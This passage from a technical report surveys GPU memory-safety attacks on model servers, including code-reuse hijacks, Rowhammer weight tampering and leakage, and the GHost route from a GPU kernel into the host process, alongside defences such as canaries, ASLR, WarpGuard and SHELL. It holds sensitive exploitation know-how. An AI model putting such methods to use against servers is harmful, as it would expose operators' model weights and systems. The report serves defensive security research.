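The attack also needed the function to save its return address on the stack. Guo and colleagues found that cuBLAS and cuDNN, two NVIDIA libraries that do much of the arithmetic in deep learning, almost never do this. The libraries are so heavily optimized that the return address normally stays in a register, where a stack overflow can't reach it. The same mistake in either library might corrupt a calculation or crash the kernel without giving an attacker control. The full attack would be more likely to work in a hastily written custom kernel.

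Finally, the attack required the size of the user's image to reach the GPU unchecked. A server that first resizes every image on the CPU, or rejects images above a certain size, would not have triggered this bug. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the length of the prompt, which servers normally limit. Similar flaws could still exist elsewhere, and only searches of real kernels can show how common they are.

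### Changing weights and stealing them

An attacker who wants to tamper with a model has to write to the memory that holds its weights. Stealing the model requires reading that memory, which starts with the same kind of bug, and a kernel that can overwrite a weight can normally read it too. But stealing is a good deal harder because the attacker also has to get the weights off the server.

One difference between corrupting a model and stealing it is the number of weights involved. Altering fewer than a thousand weights was enough to ruin ResNet-18, but a thief would want all 11 million. The gap is wider for a large language model.

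Stealing the weights also requires getting them out through the server's narrow output, whereas an attacker who only tampers with them doesn't need to receive anything back.

Park and colleagues reported degraded predictions. Guo and colleagues altered a model's weights and reported its accuracy afterwards, but their experiment did not send any weights back to the person who made the request. They also found fragments of existing GPU code that read from memory, and concluded that code reuse could read GPU memory as well as write to it. Roels and colleagues later showed that an attacker could chain such fragments to carry out any computation on the GPU, and cited the theft of machine-learning models as one reason for concern. These findings make it plausible that a hijacked kernel could read weights for an attacker.

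Researchers have also read a language model's weights out of GPU memory using Rowhammer, a method that requires the attacker to start with much more access. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the rows beside it. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used this method on an NVIDIA A6000 to flip bits in models' weights, which cut accuracy by up to 80%. They produced up to eight flips in total, which again shows how little tampering is needed to damage a model.

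Reading weights took more work than changing them. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the page tables that control which parts of GPU memory a program can reach. This gave their program access to memory belonging to others, which they used to leak language-model weights. They also changed one branch in the cuBLAS code, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Like the Mind Control Attack, that change sabotaged the code without changing the weights.

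In both Rowhammer studies, the attacker runs their own CUDA program on the victim's GPU. The 2026 attack also assumed that the GPU's memory error correction was off. A program already running on the machine can save or send what it reads by ordinary means. Someone who can only submit images or prompts to a model server lacks those means, so the leak in the 2026 study is not evidence that a request could cause the same leak.

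An operator can detect altered weights by comparing them with the original file, and can undo the change by loading a clean copy, although the attacker could alter them again. Theft can leave the weights unchanged, so the same comparison would not detect it, and restarting the server would not recover the stolen copy.

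## Which memory protections GPUs have, and how well they work

The instructions hidden in an image ran on an A100 in 2024 because the GPU let data run as code. A CPU would normally have blocked that attack. Processors manage memory in fixed-size blocks called pages, and each page of CPU memory has permissions. Most systems ensure that no page is both writable and executable, a policy called W^X ("write or execute").

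### Page permissions

Guo and colleagues examined memory permissions on NVIDIA GPUs by copying a GPU's memory and reconstructing its page table with the help of NVIDIA's published driver source code. Each page's entry had a bit that could make the page read-only, but the driver left it unset even for pages containing code. The entries had no bit to forbid execution, so a hijacked thread could execute data in global memory or on its own stack, though not in shared memory.

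They got the same results on GPUs from four generations, Volta to Ada Lovelace, with drivers released between July 2021 and March 2024.

When the researchers set the read-only bit for a page while a program was running, the program could no longer change that page. NVIDIA could therefore change the driver to make code read-only, which would block the step in the Mind Control Attack that replaced a model's kernels. In principle, the same bit could protect weights from tampering, since they don't change while the server is running, but it wouldn't stop theft, because kernels would still need to read them.

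Stopping injected code is harder. The page-table format would need an execute bit and the GPU would have to check it, so the fix probably requires new hardware.

Direct tests of page permissions seem to stop at Ada Lovelace, and the evidence on Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA's later data-center generations, is indirect. The most recent statement is in *WarpGuard* by Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at NVIDIA. (Santos-Grueiro's defence of the same name is a different system.) They write that NVIDIA's GPU memory "has no execute-permission bit" and recommend W^X for future hardware. They make no exception for newer chips, and NVIDIA employees are in a position to know. But they ran their experiments on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with an Ampere GPU, and did not test Hopper or Blackwell.

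Other weaknesses persist on Hopper. Singh and colleagues found that their deliberate memory errors had the same effects on a GH200 as on two Ampere GPUs. Santos-Grueiro tested a defence against a small set of control-flow attacks on several GPUs, including an H100, which suggests that Hopper does not block such hijacks by itself.

### Code reuse

Even if GPUs adopted W^X, attackers could turn to code reuse, as they did on CPUs. Guo and colleagues found the same extra code in GPU memory with every CUDA program they ran. It belonged to NVIDIA's driver library, which handles tasks such as printing and memory management.

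This code contained 190 return instructions, 52 of which ended fragments that an attacker could chain together. Seven of those fragments could corrupt memory, which was enough to overwrite a model's weights, but Guo and colleagues concluded that the set was too limited for arbitrary computation. In one version of the library, they also found 156 fragments that end in a jump instead of a return, but 151 of these only moved values between registers.

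Roels and colleagues at KU Leuven studied what an attacker could do if NVIDIA fixed page permissions. Their hypothetical target was the simple inference-like service described earlier. They assumed that W^X, ASLR and stack canaries were all in place, although their test card, a Quadro T400 from the Turing generation, doesn't support W^X. Their result is more worrying than the 2024 one because the attacker has more defences to get past.

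NVIDIA publishes little documentation for its GPU instruction set, so Roels and colleagues worked out enough of it to write their own decoder. In the library code that every CUDA program loads, they found 278 usable fragments, more than five times as many as the earlier team found. They also found a use for fragments that the earlier team had ruled out because those fragments cannot pass control onward by themselves.

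Roels and colleagues used MINDOP, a small language designed for judging how expressive an attack is, to measure what an attacker could compute with code fragments from NVIDIA's library. They reproduced every type of operation in the language using only those fragments. This made the set Turing-complete, meaning that with enough time and memory it could carry out any calculation a computer can. The researchers found only one fragment for addition and one for adding one to a number, and had to build subtraction and multiplication from several fragments.

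An attacker therefore doesn't need the model's own kernels to contain anything useful beyond the original bug. The researchers also found supplementary fragments in machine-learning libraries, with 34 in cuBLAS, 1,197 in cuDNN and 8,317 in PyTorch's GPU code, but none of the self-sufficient kind that a chain needs to start. TensorFlow had 606 self-sufficient fragments. If NVIDIA removed the usable fragments from its own library, a server built on TensorFlow would remain exposed, while one built on PyTorch might be much safer unless another component contained self-sufficient fragments.

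Roels and colleagues counted 104 fragments in the library that load a new position for the stack, which lets a chain branch and loop. They said that removing these fragments would take a thorough overhaul. Earlier attempts to compile CPU programs without usable fragments never removed all of them. The researchers instead suggested studying whether defences that protect return addresses and function pointers on CPUs could work on GPUs.

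An attacker who could run arbitrary computations on the GPU could compress or encode the weights but would still need a way to get them past the host process.

The attacker also needs to know which versions of CUDA and its driver the server uses, because the fragments change between versions. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and about a third of the fragments make the threads in a warp wait for one another. If the attack sends those threads down different code paths, the kernel can freeze.

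The original bug also has to reach a stored code address, such as a return address. According to Guo and colleagues, NVIDIA's compiler saves a return address on the stack only when it can't easily keep the address in a register, for example when a function calls itself or has too many variables. Roels and colleagues demonstrated their attack on a deliberately vulnerable program, not a production model server, so their experiment shows that code reuse is powerful once such a bug exists, but not how common such bugs are.

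### Canaries and address randomization

Because GPUs lack W^X, the main defenses against a hijack through a GPU memory bug are canaries and ASLR. Roels and colleagues found that both are weaker on GPUs than on CPUs.

NVIDIA's compiler adds canaries if the developer turns on an option. Even then, it leaves them out of functions it considers low-risk, including those with only small buffers. The researchers hijacked one of these functions. They recommend that the compiler omit a canary only when it can prove every memory access in the function is safe.

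The other problem is that the canary's secret value stays the same after it catches an overflow. The GPU kernel stops, but the host process keeps running and launches later kernels with the same value, so an attacker can keep guessing it. Roels and colleagues recommend a fresh canary for each kernel launch. They expect the overhead to be negligible because launching a kernel is already fairly slow, but they did not measure it.

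Until then, an operator could restart the host process after a failed check, since a new process gets a new canary. Reloading the weights can take a while for a large model, and an attacker could force repeated restarts to keep the service offline, but that is still better than letting them guess the canary indefinitely.

ASLR has a similar weakness, and Roels and colleagues called the GPU version "a mere nuisance for attackers". It randomizes up to 20 bits of certain addresses, but only when the process starts. It also moves all the code by the same amount, so the distance between any two pieces of code stays the same, and a leak of one code address can reveal the others.

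Roels and colleagues disagree with the 2024 paper by Guo and colleagues on two points. Guo and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA had not adopted stack canaries on its GPUs. They also reported that the driver library always loaded at a fixed address, even with full randomization, but Roels and colleagues found that the address changed.

The two teams may have examined different software. Guo and colleagues mostly used a 2021 driver and CUDA 11.4, and checked their main findings on versions up to CUDA 12.4. Roels and colleagues used CUDA 12.6. NVIDIA could have changed how it loads the library between these versions, though neither paper establishes this. It may also matter that the compiler adds canaries only on request, since anyone who examined ordinary GPU programs might see none.

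The disagreement affects which fix should come first. If the library still loads at a fixed address on some systems, NVIDIA should randomize it, as Guo and colleagues recommended. If it already moves, it would be more useful to place separate pieces of code independently, or to randomize them more often. Neither team thought the existing ASLR would stop a determined attacker. Guo and colleagues added that an attacker might learn addresses indirectly through side channels, for example by timing memory accesses.

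Santos-Grueiro cites *Demystifying and Exploiting ASLR on NVIDIA GPUs*, a paper at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, among recent work that weakens the assumption that programs on a GPU are isolated. An operator shouldn't count on ASLR to keep an attacker from the weights, whichever team is right about the driver library.

### Checking memory accesses

Canaries and ASLR help only after a program has started to misuse memory. A more thorough defence would catch the bad access itself. Most designs do this by tracking where each buffer begins and ends.

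Suppose a server reserves 4,000 bytes for a request and the weights start immediately after. If a kernel tries to write to the 4,001st byte, the GPU allows it because the address is valid. A bounds checker compares the address with the limits of the buffer the kernel was supposed to use, and blocks the write because it falls outside them. It can also block a read that would leak the weights. Control-flow defences stop neither the write nor the read, because neither changes a code address.

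cuCatch, a debugging tool from 2023, adds such checks when a developer compiles a CUDA program. It keeps a table with one entry per buffer. Where possible, each pointer carries the number of its table entry in its unused upper bits, so the program can find the right limits quickly. According to Guo and colleagues, cuCatch slows programs much less than Compute Sanitizer, NVIDIA's standard debugging tool, which intercepts instructions as the program runs. Neither tool catches every error.

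Ibn Ziad and colleagues, some of whom developed cuCatch, later argued that earlier designs of this kind tend to use a lot of memory or scale poorly. Their criticism covered cuCatch and GPUShield, the region-based bounds checker that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2022. Their alternative, GPUArmor, also keeps a table of buffers but divides the work between software and new hardware. They based its design on how real GPU programs use memory, which differs from how CPU programs do.

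Let-Me-In, a 2025 design from another group, stores information about a buffer's limits in the pointer itself. It also needs changes to the GPU.

An approach with less overhead puts a canary before and after every buffer, not just those on the stack, and periodically checks whether the canaries have changed. GMOD and clARMOR work this way on existing GPUs with little slowdown. But they can't detect a write that jumps over the canary or an out-of-bounds read, which changes nothing, so they would miss a bug that leaks weights without altering memory.

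The designs' coverage is hard to compare because each team has tended to write its own tests. cuCatch's developers used 56 tests that they did not release, while CuSafe, a tool published in 2026, came with 33 public ones. Singh and colleagues built the 149 small programs in GMSBench so that researchers could compare tools on the same errors. In a typical test, a program stores a known value in memory, makes one deliberate mistake and checks whether the value has changed or leaked. This confirms that the mistake caused a memory error, so researchers can then test whether a tool catches it.

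So far, Singh and colleagues have reported GMSBench results only for Compute Sanitizer. Its main memory checker caught 18 of the 144 errors it was meant to find, with the same results on all three GPUs. It missed overflows from one ordinary global-memory buffer into a neighbouring buffer that was still allocated, which is how an oversized request could reach the weights. It also missed all 28 stack errors that stayed within a thread's local memory, where the 2024 attack began.

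The benchmark includes many variants of each error to expose blind spots and does not try to match how often they occur in real software, so Compute Sanitizer would not necessarily miss seven out of eight bugs there. But a clean result from the tool is still weak evidence that a kernel is safe. There are no equivalent figures yet for cuCatch, GPUArmor or Let-Me-In, so claims that one of them covers more than another rest on tests that aren't directly comparable.

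### Checking where the program goes next

Control-flow integrity lets a program jump only to approved destinations. Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard applies this to compiled CUDA code. It is designed to catch a corrupted code address before the GPU uses it, but it does not prevent the write that corrupts the address.

When a function is called, WarpGuard records where it should return, along with a code that an attacker can't forge without a secret key. It compares this record with the actual return address when the function finishes. For calls through function pointers, it lists the possible destinations using information in the compiled program and blocks all others.

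In Santos-Grueiro's tests, WarpGuard stopped the attacks on every return and jump it covered. It found 154 sets of permitted destinations, but in 15 cases it didn't have enough information to build one. Some sets contained several functions, so an attacker could still swap one permitted function for another. WarpGuard also doesn't stop an overflow from changing the weights directly.

WarpGuard also added 800% to 928% to the running time of the longer programs tested. Few companies would accept that slowdown on an expensive GPU. However, most of the delay came from the general-purpose tool that inserted the checks as the program ran. The main parts of the checking logic each added less than 1.3%.

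Santos-Grueiro therefore also tried patching the compiled code in advance, which avoided the slow tool. This version works only on reviewed code for one GPU generation. Of 59 compiled GPU files searched, 17 contained places it could protect. The approach could become practical, but it isn't ready to protect an arbitrary model server.

WarpGuard, by Lindenmeier and colleagues, records the path that a program takes and sends it to a separate verifier, which compares it with a map of permitted paths. It detects attacks but doesn't block them. In one test, it caught a version of the return-address attack that Guo and colleagues published. It also logs which kernels the host launches and with what settings, so a reviewer could notice if an attacker replaced one legitimate kernel with another. In the prototype, a person has to review this log manually.

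Lindenmeier and colleagues measured the slowdown for eight AI models on the Jetson board. Depending on the model, throughput fell by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9 when the system recorded only function entries, and by a factor of 15.5 to 120 when it recorded every short block of instructions. The system does not cover injected code. It also stores its records in GPU memory before sending them, so a hijacked kernel might alter them first, though sending them more often leaves less time for this.

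Detecting a hijack late is probably more useful against theft than against tampering. Copying a large model through the server's normal output would be slow, so an operator alerted after the hijack could still stop most of the transfer.

### What an operator can use now

In 2025, Roels and colleagues wrote that none of the academic proposals for protecting GPUs from memory exploits had been adopted in practice. Some were too slow, some left whole areas of memory unprotected, and others required new hardware. Some of the main options are much closer to use than others.

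| Defence | Works on existing NVIDIA GPUs? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASLR | Yes, but not with vGPU | In use; follows the operating system's setting |
| Stack canaries | Yes | Optional in NVIDIA's compiler |
| Read-only code pages | Yes | Needs a driver change; unused on the GPUs tested in 2024 |
| Non-executable data pages | No | Recommended for future hardware |
| Compute Sanitizer | Yes | Available for debugging; too slow for normal serving |
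| cuCatch | Yes, after recompiling | Debugging tool from research |
| GPUArmor and Let-Me-In | No | Research designs |
| Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard | Yes | Research prototype |
| Lindenmeier and colleagues' WarpGuard | Yes | Research prototype |

Even the available defences may not cover a whole server. An operator who turns on canaries protects only the code they compile themselves, and much of a model server's GPU code comes from NVIDIA already compiled. cuCatch has the same limit. NVIDIA could do more than any single operator by compiling its own libraries with canaries and making code pages read-only.

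NVIDIA also sells confidential computing, which uses security hardware on the GPU to isolate a program from other software on the machine. This can be very useful when a company rents a server it doesn't fully trust. But a malicious request arrives through the program's normal interface, and the faulty kernel that processes it is part of the protected program, so the kernel would still have access to the weights.

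## From the GPU to the host process: the GHost attack and its proposed fix

Hijacked GPU code can read a model's weights, but the host process controls what leaves the server. This barrier holds only if the GPU cannot access the host process's own memory, and on many recent Linux machines it can. In *GHost in the Shell*, published at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Roh, Choi and colleagues at Seoul National University used this access to take over a host process from a hijacked GPU kernel. The symposium's reviewers described it as the first attack on the host's memory from a GPU kernel.

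The attack relies on Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), a feature of Linux and NVIDIA's driver that lets GPU code access the host process's memory directly.

### What HMM changed

In a traditional CUDA program, the host copies data to and from the GPU. If a bug makes a kernel try to access an address in ordinary host memory, the access fails because the GPU can't reach that memory.

NVIDIA loosened this separation in 2013 with unified memory, but programmers had to request it with a special call, so a program shared only the buffers its programmer chose, and the GPU still could not access the rest of the host's memory.

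HMM, which NVIDIA introduced in CUDA 12.2 in 2023, removes the need for the special call. According to NVIDIA's *Simplifying GPU Application Development with Heterogeneous Memory Management*, GPU code can access all memory the program has allocated in the ordinary way, as well as CPU stack variables, global variables and files mapped into memory. The Linux documentation, *Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM)*, states more generally that any valid pointer on the CPU is also valid on the device.

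This saves programmers a lot of work. NVIDIA told them they no longer had to worry about "accidentally exposing system allocated memory to a CUDA kernel", by which it meant that their programs would still work if they did. But that memory holds the host's return addresses and function pointers, which makes it a valuable target for an attacker.

Host pages are not in the GPU's page table at first. When a kernel accesses one, the GPU raises a page fault, which pauses the access and alerts the driver. The driver moves the page into GPU memory, updates the GPU's page table and lets the kernel continue. The access fails if the host process has no memory mapped at that address, but the driver doesn't check whether the programmer meant to share that memory with the GPU.

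NVIDIA's software turns HMM on automatically if the machine meets these requirements:

- a 64-bit x86 processor
- a GPU from the Turing generation or later, which includes Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper
- CUDA 12.2 or later, with the open-source version of driver 535 or later
- Linux kernel 6.1.24 or later in the 6.1 series, 6.2.11 or later in the 6.2 series, or any version from 6.3

Roh and colleagues note that few production programs use HMM yet. That offers little protection, because HMM also exposes the memory of programs that were not designed to use it.

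### How the attack reaches the host

The attack begins with the attacker's instructions already running on the GPU, inside the victim's program. Taking over the host process requires two more steps.

The attacker first has to learn where things are in the host's memory, because Linux randomizes the layout and writing to the wrong place would probably crash the process. Roh and colleagues found that NVIDIA's CUDA runtime library, which CUDA programs load, exposed the layout. It placed one region at the same address in every run, and data there led to a record of where the process kept its code, heap, stack and libraries. The GPU code could read this record without guessing any addresses.

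The attacker then overwrites a stored code address, which the researchers did in two ways. One attack replaced a return address on the host's stack while the host was waiting for the GPU to finish. The other replaced an entry in the CUDA library's table of function pointers, which NVIDIA had left writable. When the host process next used the altered address, it jumped to code the attacker had chosen.

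The usual CPU defences do little against this attack. By this point the attacker knows the memory layout, and the GPU code can overwrite the return address directly without touching a stack canary. To get around non-executable data pages, the researchers redirected the process to code it already contained.

HMM lets a GPU kernel access the memory of the process that launched it, but not the memory of other processes. In vLLM, that process would be a worker, one of the most useful processes to an attacker who wants to steal the model.

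### The PyTorch test

In the scenario closest to a model server, the attacker is a customer of a company that runs an inference service built on PyTorch. The attacker's input overflows a buffer in a GPU kernel and makes the kernel run injected instructions, as in the 2024 attack by Guo and colleagues. In GHost, those instructions then attack the host.

This attack exploits a bug that Roh and colleagues added to PyTorch themselves, although they present it as an attack on a real-world application. Their added kernel copies a request's ID into a 16-byte array without checking its length, and a function pointer is stored nearby. They call the bug similar to a known PyTorch vulnerability, but they cite the 2016 study by Di and colleagues for this, which used small test programs. They also cite user reports of invalid memory accesses in PyTorch and cuBLAS, but their attack doesn't use any of the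 reported errors.

The planted kernel was also unusually easy to exploit. The paper's simplified listing includes a compiler command that turns on debugging, which disables most optimization. The pointer only ever led to one function, so an optimizing compiler would probably have called that function directly, leaving no pointer to overwrite.

Given the bug, the rest of the attack worked on a desktop with an Intel Core i7-14700K processor and an RTX 4060 graphics card, running Ubuntu 22.04, driver 570 and CUDA 12.8. A crafted input took over the GPU kernel, the injected code determined the host's memory layout, and the host process ran the attacker's chosen system commands.

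The victim was a Python process that used PyTorch for basic matrix operations. A complete server would also preprocess the input, for example by resizing an image or turning text into tokens, and the experiment doesn't show whether a malicious input would survive that. The researchers mention theft of model data as a possible consequence but did not copy any weights.

The planted bug is less of a problem for the paper's main claim, that an attacker who controls the GPU can take control of the host. That part of the attack doesn't depend on how the attacker got onto the GPU. If someone finds a real bug that lets a request hijack a kernel, the remaining steps should work on a similarly configured machine. But the paper gives no evidence that such a bug exists.

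### Hosts that run GPU code from strangers

An attacker doesn't need a memory bug if the host runs GPU code from untrusted sources. Roh and colleagues tested this with Chrome, which lets websites run small GPU programs through the WebGPU interface. Chrome runs its GPU work in a sandboxed process with limited access to the rest of the computer.

This test was more hypothetical because WebGPU doesn't accept CUDA kernels. The researchers built a malicious kernel into Chrome by hand and set it to run when the browser visited a particular website, assuming that future browser interfaces would let a website supply such a kernel itself. The kernel found the layout of Chrome's GPU process and made the process send commands of the attacker's choice to device drivers. The sandbox allowed these commands. An attacker could use them to look for a flaw in the GPU driver and gain control of the operating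 system, but the researchers did not do this.

An ordinary inference service accepts prompts and images, not kernels, so this scenario doesn't apply to it. Companies that rent out GPUs run their customers' kernels, but they usually let customers run host programs too, so a customer gains nothing by hijacking a host process they already control. The danger is greater for a service that accepts only GPU code and runs it inside a process the service controls.

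Attackers can also get from the GPU to the host without HMM. GPUBreach, the Rowhammer attack by Lin and colleagues that appeared at the same conference, can lead to a takeover of the whole system, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026). It exploits a hardware weakness in the graphics card's memory, so a fix for HMM would not stop it.

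### The SHELL defence

Roh and colleagues argue that HMM gives kernels far more access than they need. A kernel has to reach GPU memory and whatever host data the program means to share with it, but it has no reason to touch the host's return addresses. Their defence, SHELL, enforces this distinction with a modified compiler and a modified NVIDIA driver:

1. When a developer compiles the host program, the compiler finds every place where the program launches a kernel. It works backwards from the pointers passed to the kernel to identify the memory that the program means to share.
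2. The compiler changes the program so that it stores shared data separately from everything else. Shared global variables and heap data get their own regions, and shared stack variables move to the heap.
3. As the program runs, it gives the driver the location and size of each shared region, and the driver keeps them in a list.
4. When a kernel touches a host page, the GPU raises a page fault as before. The driver now checks the address against the list and moves the page only if it belongs to a shared region.

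Step 2 is necessary because the driver moves memory in 64 KB blocks. If a shared buffer and a function pointer were in the same block, a legitimate access to the buffer would move the function pointer too. The list is based on the host's code, not on what the kernel tries to access, so a hijacked kernel can't extend it by trying to access other memory.

SHELL blocked the attack in both scenarios, but the Chrome test again used a stand-in for a feature that doesn't exist yet. The researchers call it an open question how SHELL would fit into the real browser.

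To measure SHELL's overhead, they used an NVIDIA sample program that processes climate data with HMM. Over 100 runs, SHELL raised the average time from 3.109 to 3.140 seconds, or about 1%, and GPU memory use stayed the same. Handling a page fault took 12.1% longer and mapping a new shared region took 10.7% longer, but the program mapped only three regions in the whole run.

These figures come from one program that wasn't an inference server. The slowdown for a typical model server might be even smaller, because its weights and KV cache are in memory reserved on the GPU, and reading them doesn't cause these faults.

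SHELL doesn't fix the original bug or stop the attacker from hijacking the GPU, so the weights in GPU memory remain as exposed as before. The attacker again has to extract them through the server's normal output. Shared host data also remains exposed. A hijacked kernel could change a pointer or length that the host process keeps in a shared buffer and later uses without checking.

To deploy SHELL on a real server, developers would also have to recompile the host code, much of which comes from other companies. Only NVIDIA can recompile its closed-source libraries.

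For many model servers, it would be simpler to turn HMM off. NVIDIA's driver source includes settings to disable it for the whole machine or for a single process. Roh and colleagues object that programmers would then have to mark shared data by hand. That would mean extra work for developers writing new software around HMM, but a server that already reserves GPU memory and copies data explicitly should lose little or nothing.

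The researchers also considered two partial fixes. NVIDIA could randomize the region that revealed the host's memory layout, but programs that use HMM normally pass host addresses to their kernels, so an attacker could learn the layout from those addresses. An operator could sandbox the host process, but the attacker would still control the process inside the sandbox.

### NVIDIA's response

Roh and colleagues discovered the attack on April 17, 2025, and reported it to NVIDIA on June 2. They first sent a general description, then a working demonstration and a prototype of SHELL.

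It is unclear whether NVIDIA has fixed the problem. The closest thing to a public response appears to be on NVIDIA's security acknowledgements page, where the company credits two of the paper's authors, Sihyun Roh and Byoungyoung Lee, with reporting CVE-2026-24190. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), dates from May 26, 2026, almost a year after the researchers' report. It describes a missing authorization check in the driver that could let a user improperly access GPU resources. On Linux, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2026-24190 in driver versions 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01.

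This may well be a different bug. The record doesn't mention HMM, and it concerns access to GPU resources, whereas GHost gives the GPU access to host memory. It also covers Windows, while the HMM that GHost exploits is a Linux feature. One of the Windows entries applies only to the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, which are too old for HMM. NVIDIA rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10 for severity, so operators should install the update anyway, but they shouldn't assume it stops GHost.

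NVIDIA may also see the GPU's access to host memory as intended behaviour. *Unified Memory*, part of its CUDA programming guide, describes GPU access to any memory the host process owns as a normal feature of these systems. NVIDIA could stop its library from revealing the host's memory layout without changing this access.

### Which data-center servers are exposed

There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many inference servers have HMM turned on, but the defaults suggest that it is common on x86 machines with recent software. HMM requires NVIDIA's open-source driver, which the security company Quarkslab says NVIDIA has recommended for both server and consumer hardware since 2024.

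Some recent machines still don't have HMM. In *How to enable HMM on Debian?*, a user on NVIDIA's forum reports that HMM was off in December 2024 on a machine with a Tesla T4, a data-center GPU. The driver was new enough, but HMM was off because the Linux kernel lacked the necessary build options.

Virtual machines that share a GPU through vGPU are also safer by default. HMM is part of the driver component that manages unified memory, and NVIDIA's *Unified Virtual Memory (UVM)* explains that administrators have to turn this component on for each vGPU. It isn't available on vGPUs that get only a time-shared fraction of a GPU. So although vGPU made the 2024 attack on image classifiers easier, it would normally block the route from the GPU to the host.

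Confidential computing blocks this route, though it does not stop a faulty kernel from accessing the weights. According to a comment in NVIDIA's driver code, the GPU can access only pages in its own memory in this mode. This conflicts with HMM, so the driver turns HMM off.

On NVIDIA's newest data-center systems (Grace Hopper, GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin), the CPU and GPU can address each other's memory in hardware. The driver turns HMM off because these systems don't need it, but GPU code can still reach ordinary host memory.

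| System | Can GPU code reach ordinary host memory by default? |
|---|---|
| x86 server that meets all the HMM requirements | Yes, through HMM |
| x86 server whose Linux kernel lacks HMM support | No |
| Virtual machine using vGPU | No |
| x86 server with GPU confidential computing on | No |
| Grace Hopper, GB200, GB300 or Vera Rubin | Yes, through hardware |

These newer systems have two memory modes. In the older mode, the operating system treats CPU and GPU memory as a single pool, while in the newer one, the driver manages GPU memory separately. Pathak (2025), in *Understanding GB200 Performance Impact of Memory Spillover in NUMA Mode*, described the older mode as the default on GB200 systems at Crusoe, a cloud provider. NVIDIA recommends the newer mode for most workloads in *Understanding Memory Management on Hardware-Coherent Platforms*. The newer mode is already the default when operators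 install the driver through NVIDIA's tool for Kubernetes, a system for managing large clusters, and it becomes the general default with driver R615.

The newer mode mainly keeps the operating system from using GPU memory as ordinary memory. It doesn't restore the old separation between the two memories, because the GPU can still access host memory over the hardware link. Operators therefore shouldn't treat the mode as a defence against an attack like GHost.

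Roh and colleagues did not test GHost on any of these systems, and the details of the attack might have to change. Their defence, SHELL, would probably need a redesign too, because it checks page faults. According to NVIDIA, the GPU on Grace Hopper uses page-table entries that the CPU has already created, so a kernel could read a host page without causing a fault for SHELL to check.

An operator can check whether HMM is on in an x86 machine by running nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's status tool, which shows "HMM" as the addressing mode when it is. CUDA programs can also query the pageable memory access property, which shows whether the GPU can reach ordinary host memory through either HMM or hardware.

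## Whether real GPU kernels contain exploitable bugs

Guo et al. and Roh et al. each planted a bug in the GPU code they attacked. Researchers have recently found dozens of memory bugs in real GPU code, in software including PyTorch, NVIDIA's image decoders and vLLM, but they did not show a request taking over a GPU kernel on a model server.

A memory bug threatens a server only if a request can trigger it. Many known bugs don't meet this condition because they depend on values the sender doesn't choose. To hijack the server, the sender must also be able to use the bug to change what the GPU runs.

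### Fuzzing PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones break it. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed the basic operations that deep-learning frameworks use to build models, such as convolution, pooling and matrix multiplication. It varied each operation's settings and array sizes because these determine which memory addresses a kernel uses. Most earlier deep-learning fuzzers varied the structure of the network instead.

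A convolution, for example, slides a small grid of weights across an image. Its stride is how far the grid moves each time, its padding is the border added around the image, and its dilation is the spacing between the grid's cells. The size of the output, rounded down, follows from these settings:

output size = (input size + 2 × padding − dilation × (grid size − 1) − 1) ÷ stride + 1

PyTorch would reject most random combinations of settings, so GPU-Fuzz used 45 rules that the researchers took from the documentation of 13 kinds of operation. Under one such rule, an image 128 pixels wide, with a grid of 5 and padding, dilation and stride all set to 1, gives an output 126 wide. A constraint solver then found settings that obeyed the rules. After each test, GPU-Fuzz picked one setting, ruled out its current value and ran the solver again, which pushed the search towards unusual combinations.

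GPU-Fuzz found 13 previously unknown bugs: seven in PyTorch 2.3.1, two in TensorFlow 2.20.0 and four in PaddlePaddle 2.6.1. The tests ran on an NVIDIA H100, and Compute Sanitizer checked each one for memory errors. Seven of the 13 bugs were memory access violations, made up of five invalid writes and two out-of-bounds reads. In five of these seven cases, the program continued without reporting an error. Most of the other six bugs made the operation fail with an error message.

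When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed 11 of the bugs and fixed another. PyTorch 2.3.1 was released in 2024, so the results don't show how many of the bugs remain in current versions.

The researchers also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, a fuzzer that varies network structure. In four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz reported about 26 memory errors per run and NNSmith reported none. Many of the 26 were presumably repeats, since the whole project found only seven distinct memory violations.

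One of the PyTorch bugs was in transposed convolution, an operation that usually enlarges an image. The host code counted the output's elements correctly but stored the count in a 32-bit integer, which can't hold a number above about 2.1 billion. The count overflowed, so PyTorch launched the kernel with the wrong number of threads, and some threads wrote outside the output buffer. To trigger this, GPU-Fuzz used a stride that PyTorch accepts but a real model would be very unlikely to have.

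### Trying to prove that kernels are safe

Fuzzing finds a bug only by triggering it. In *KernelArmor* (2026), Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues at NVIDIA and Stanford University tried to prove that kernels are safe for every permitted input.

In KernelArmor, a language model first adds annotations to a kernel, such as a statement that an index is always smaller than the length of its buffer. A separate check confirms that the model changed only the annotations. The program VerCors then tries to prove that the kernel is safe, given the stated assumptions about its input. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises the annotations, for up to 12 rounds.

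The team tested 740 instances containing 1,370 kernels. An instance is one implementation of a task, which can include several kernels and the host code that launches them. KernelArmor reported a potential bug in 78.6% of the instances and established that 11.4% were safe.

| Code tested | Instances | Proved safe | Potential bug | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated solutions to KernelBench | 648 | 48 | 540 | 60 |
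| SOL-ExecBench, based on production and new AI workloads | 64 | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Optimized production-grade code | 28 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 740 | 84 | 582 | 74 |

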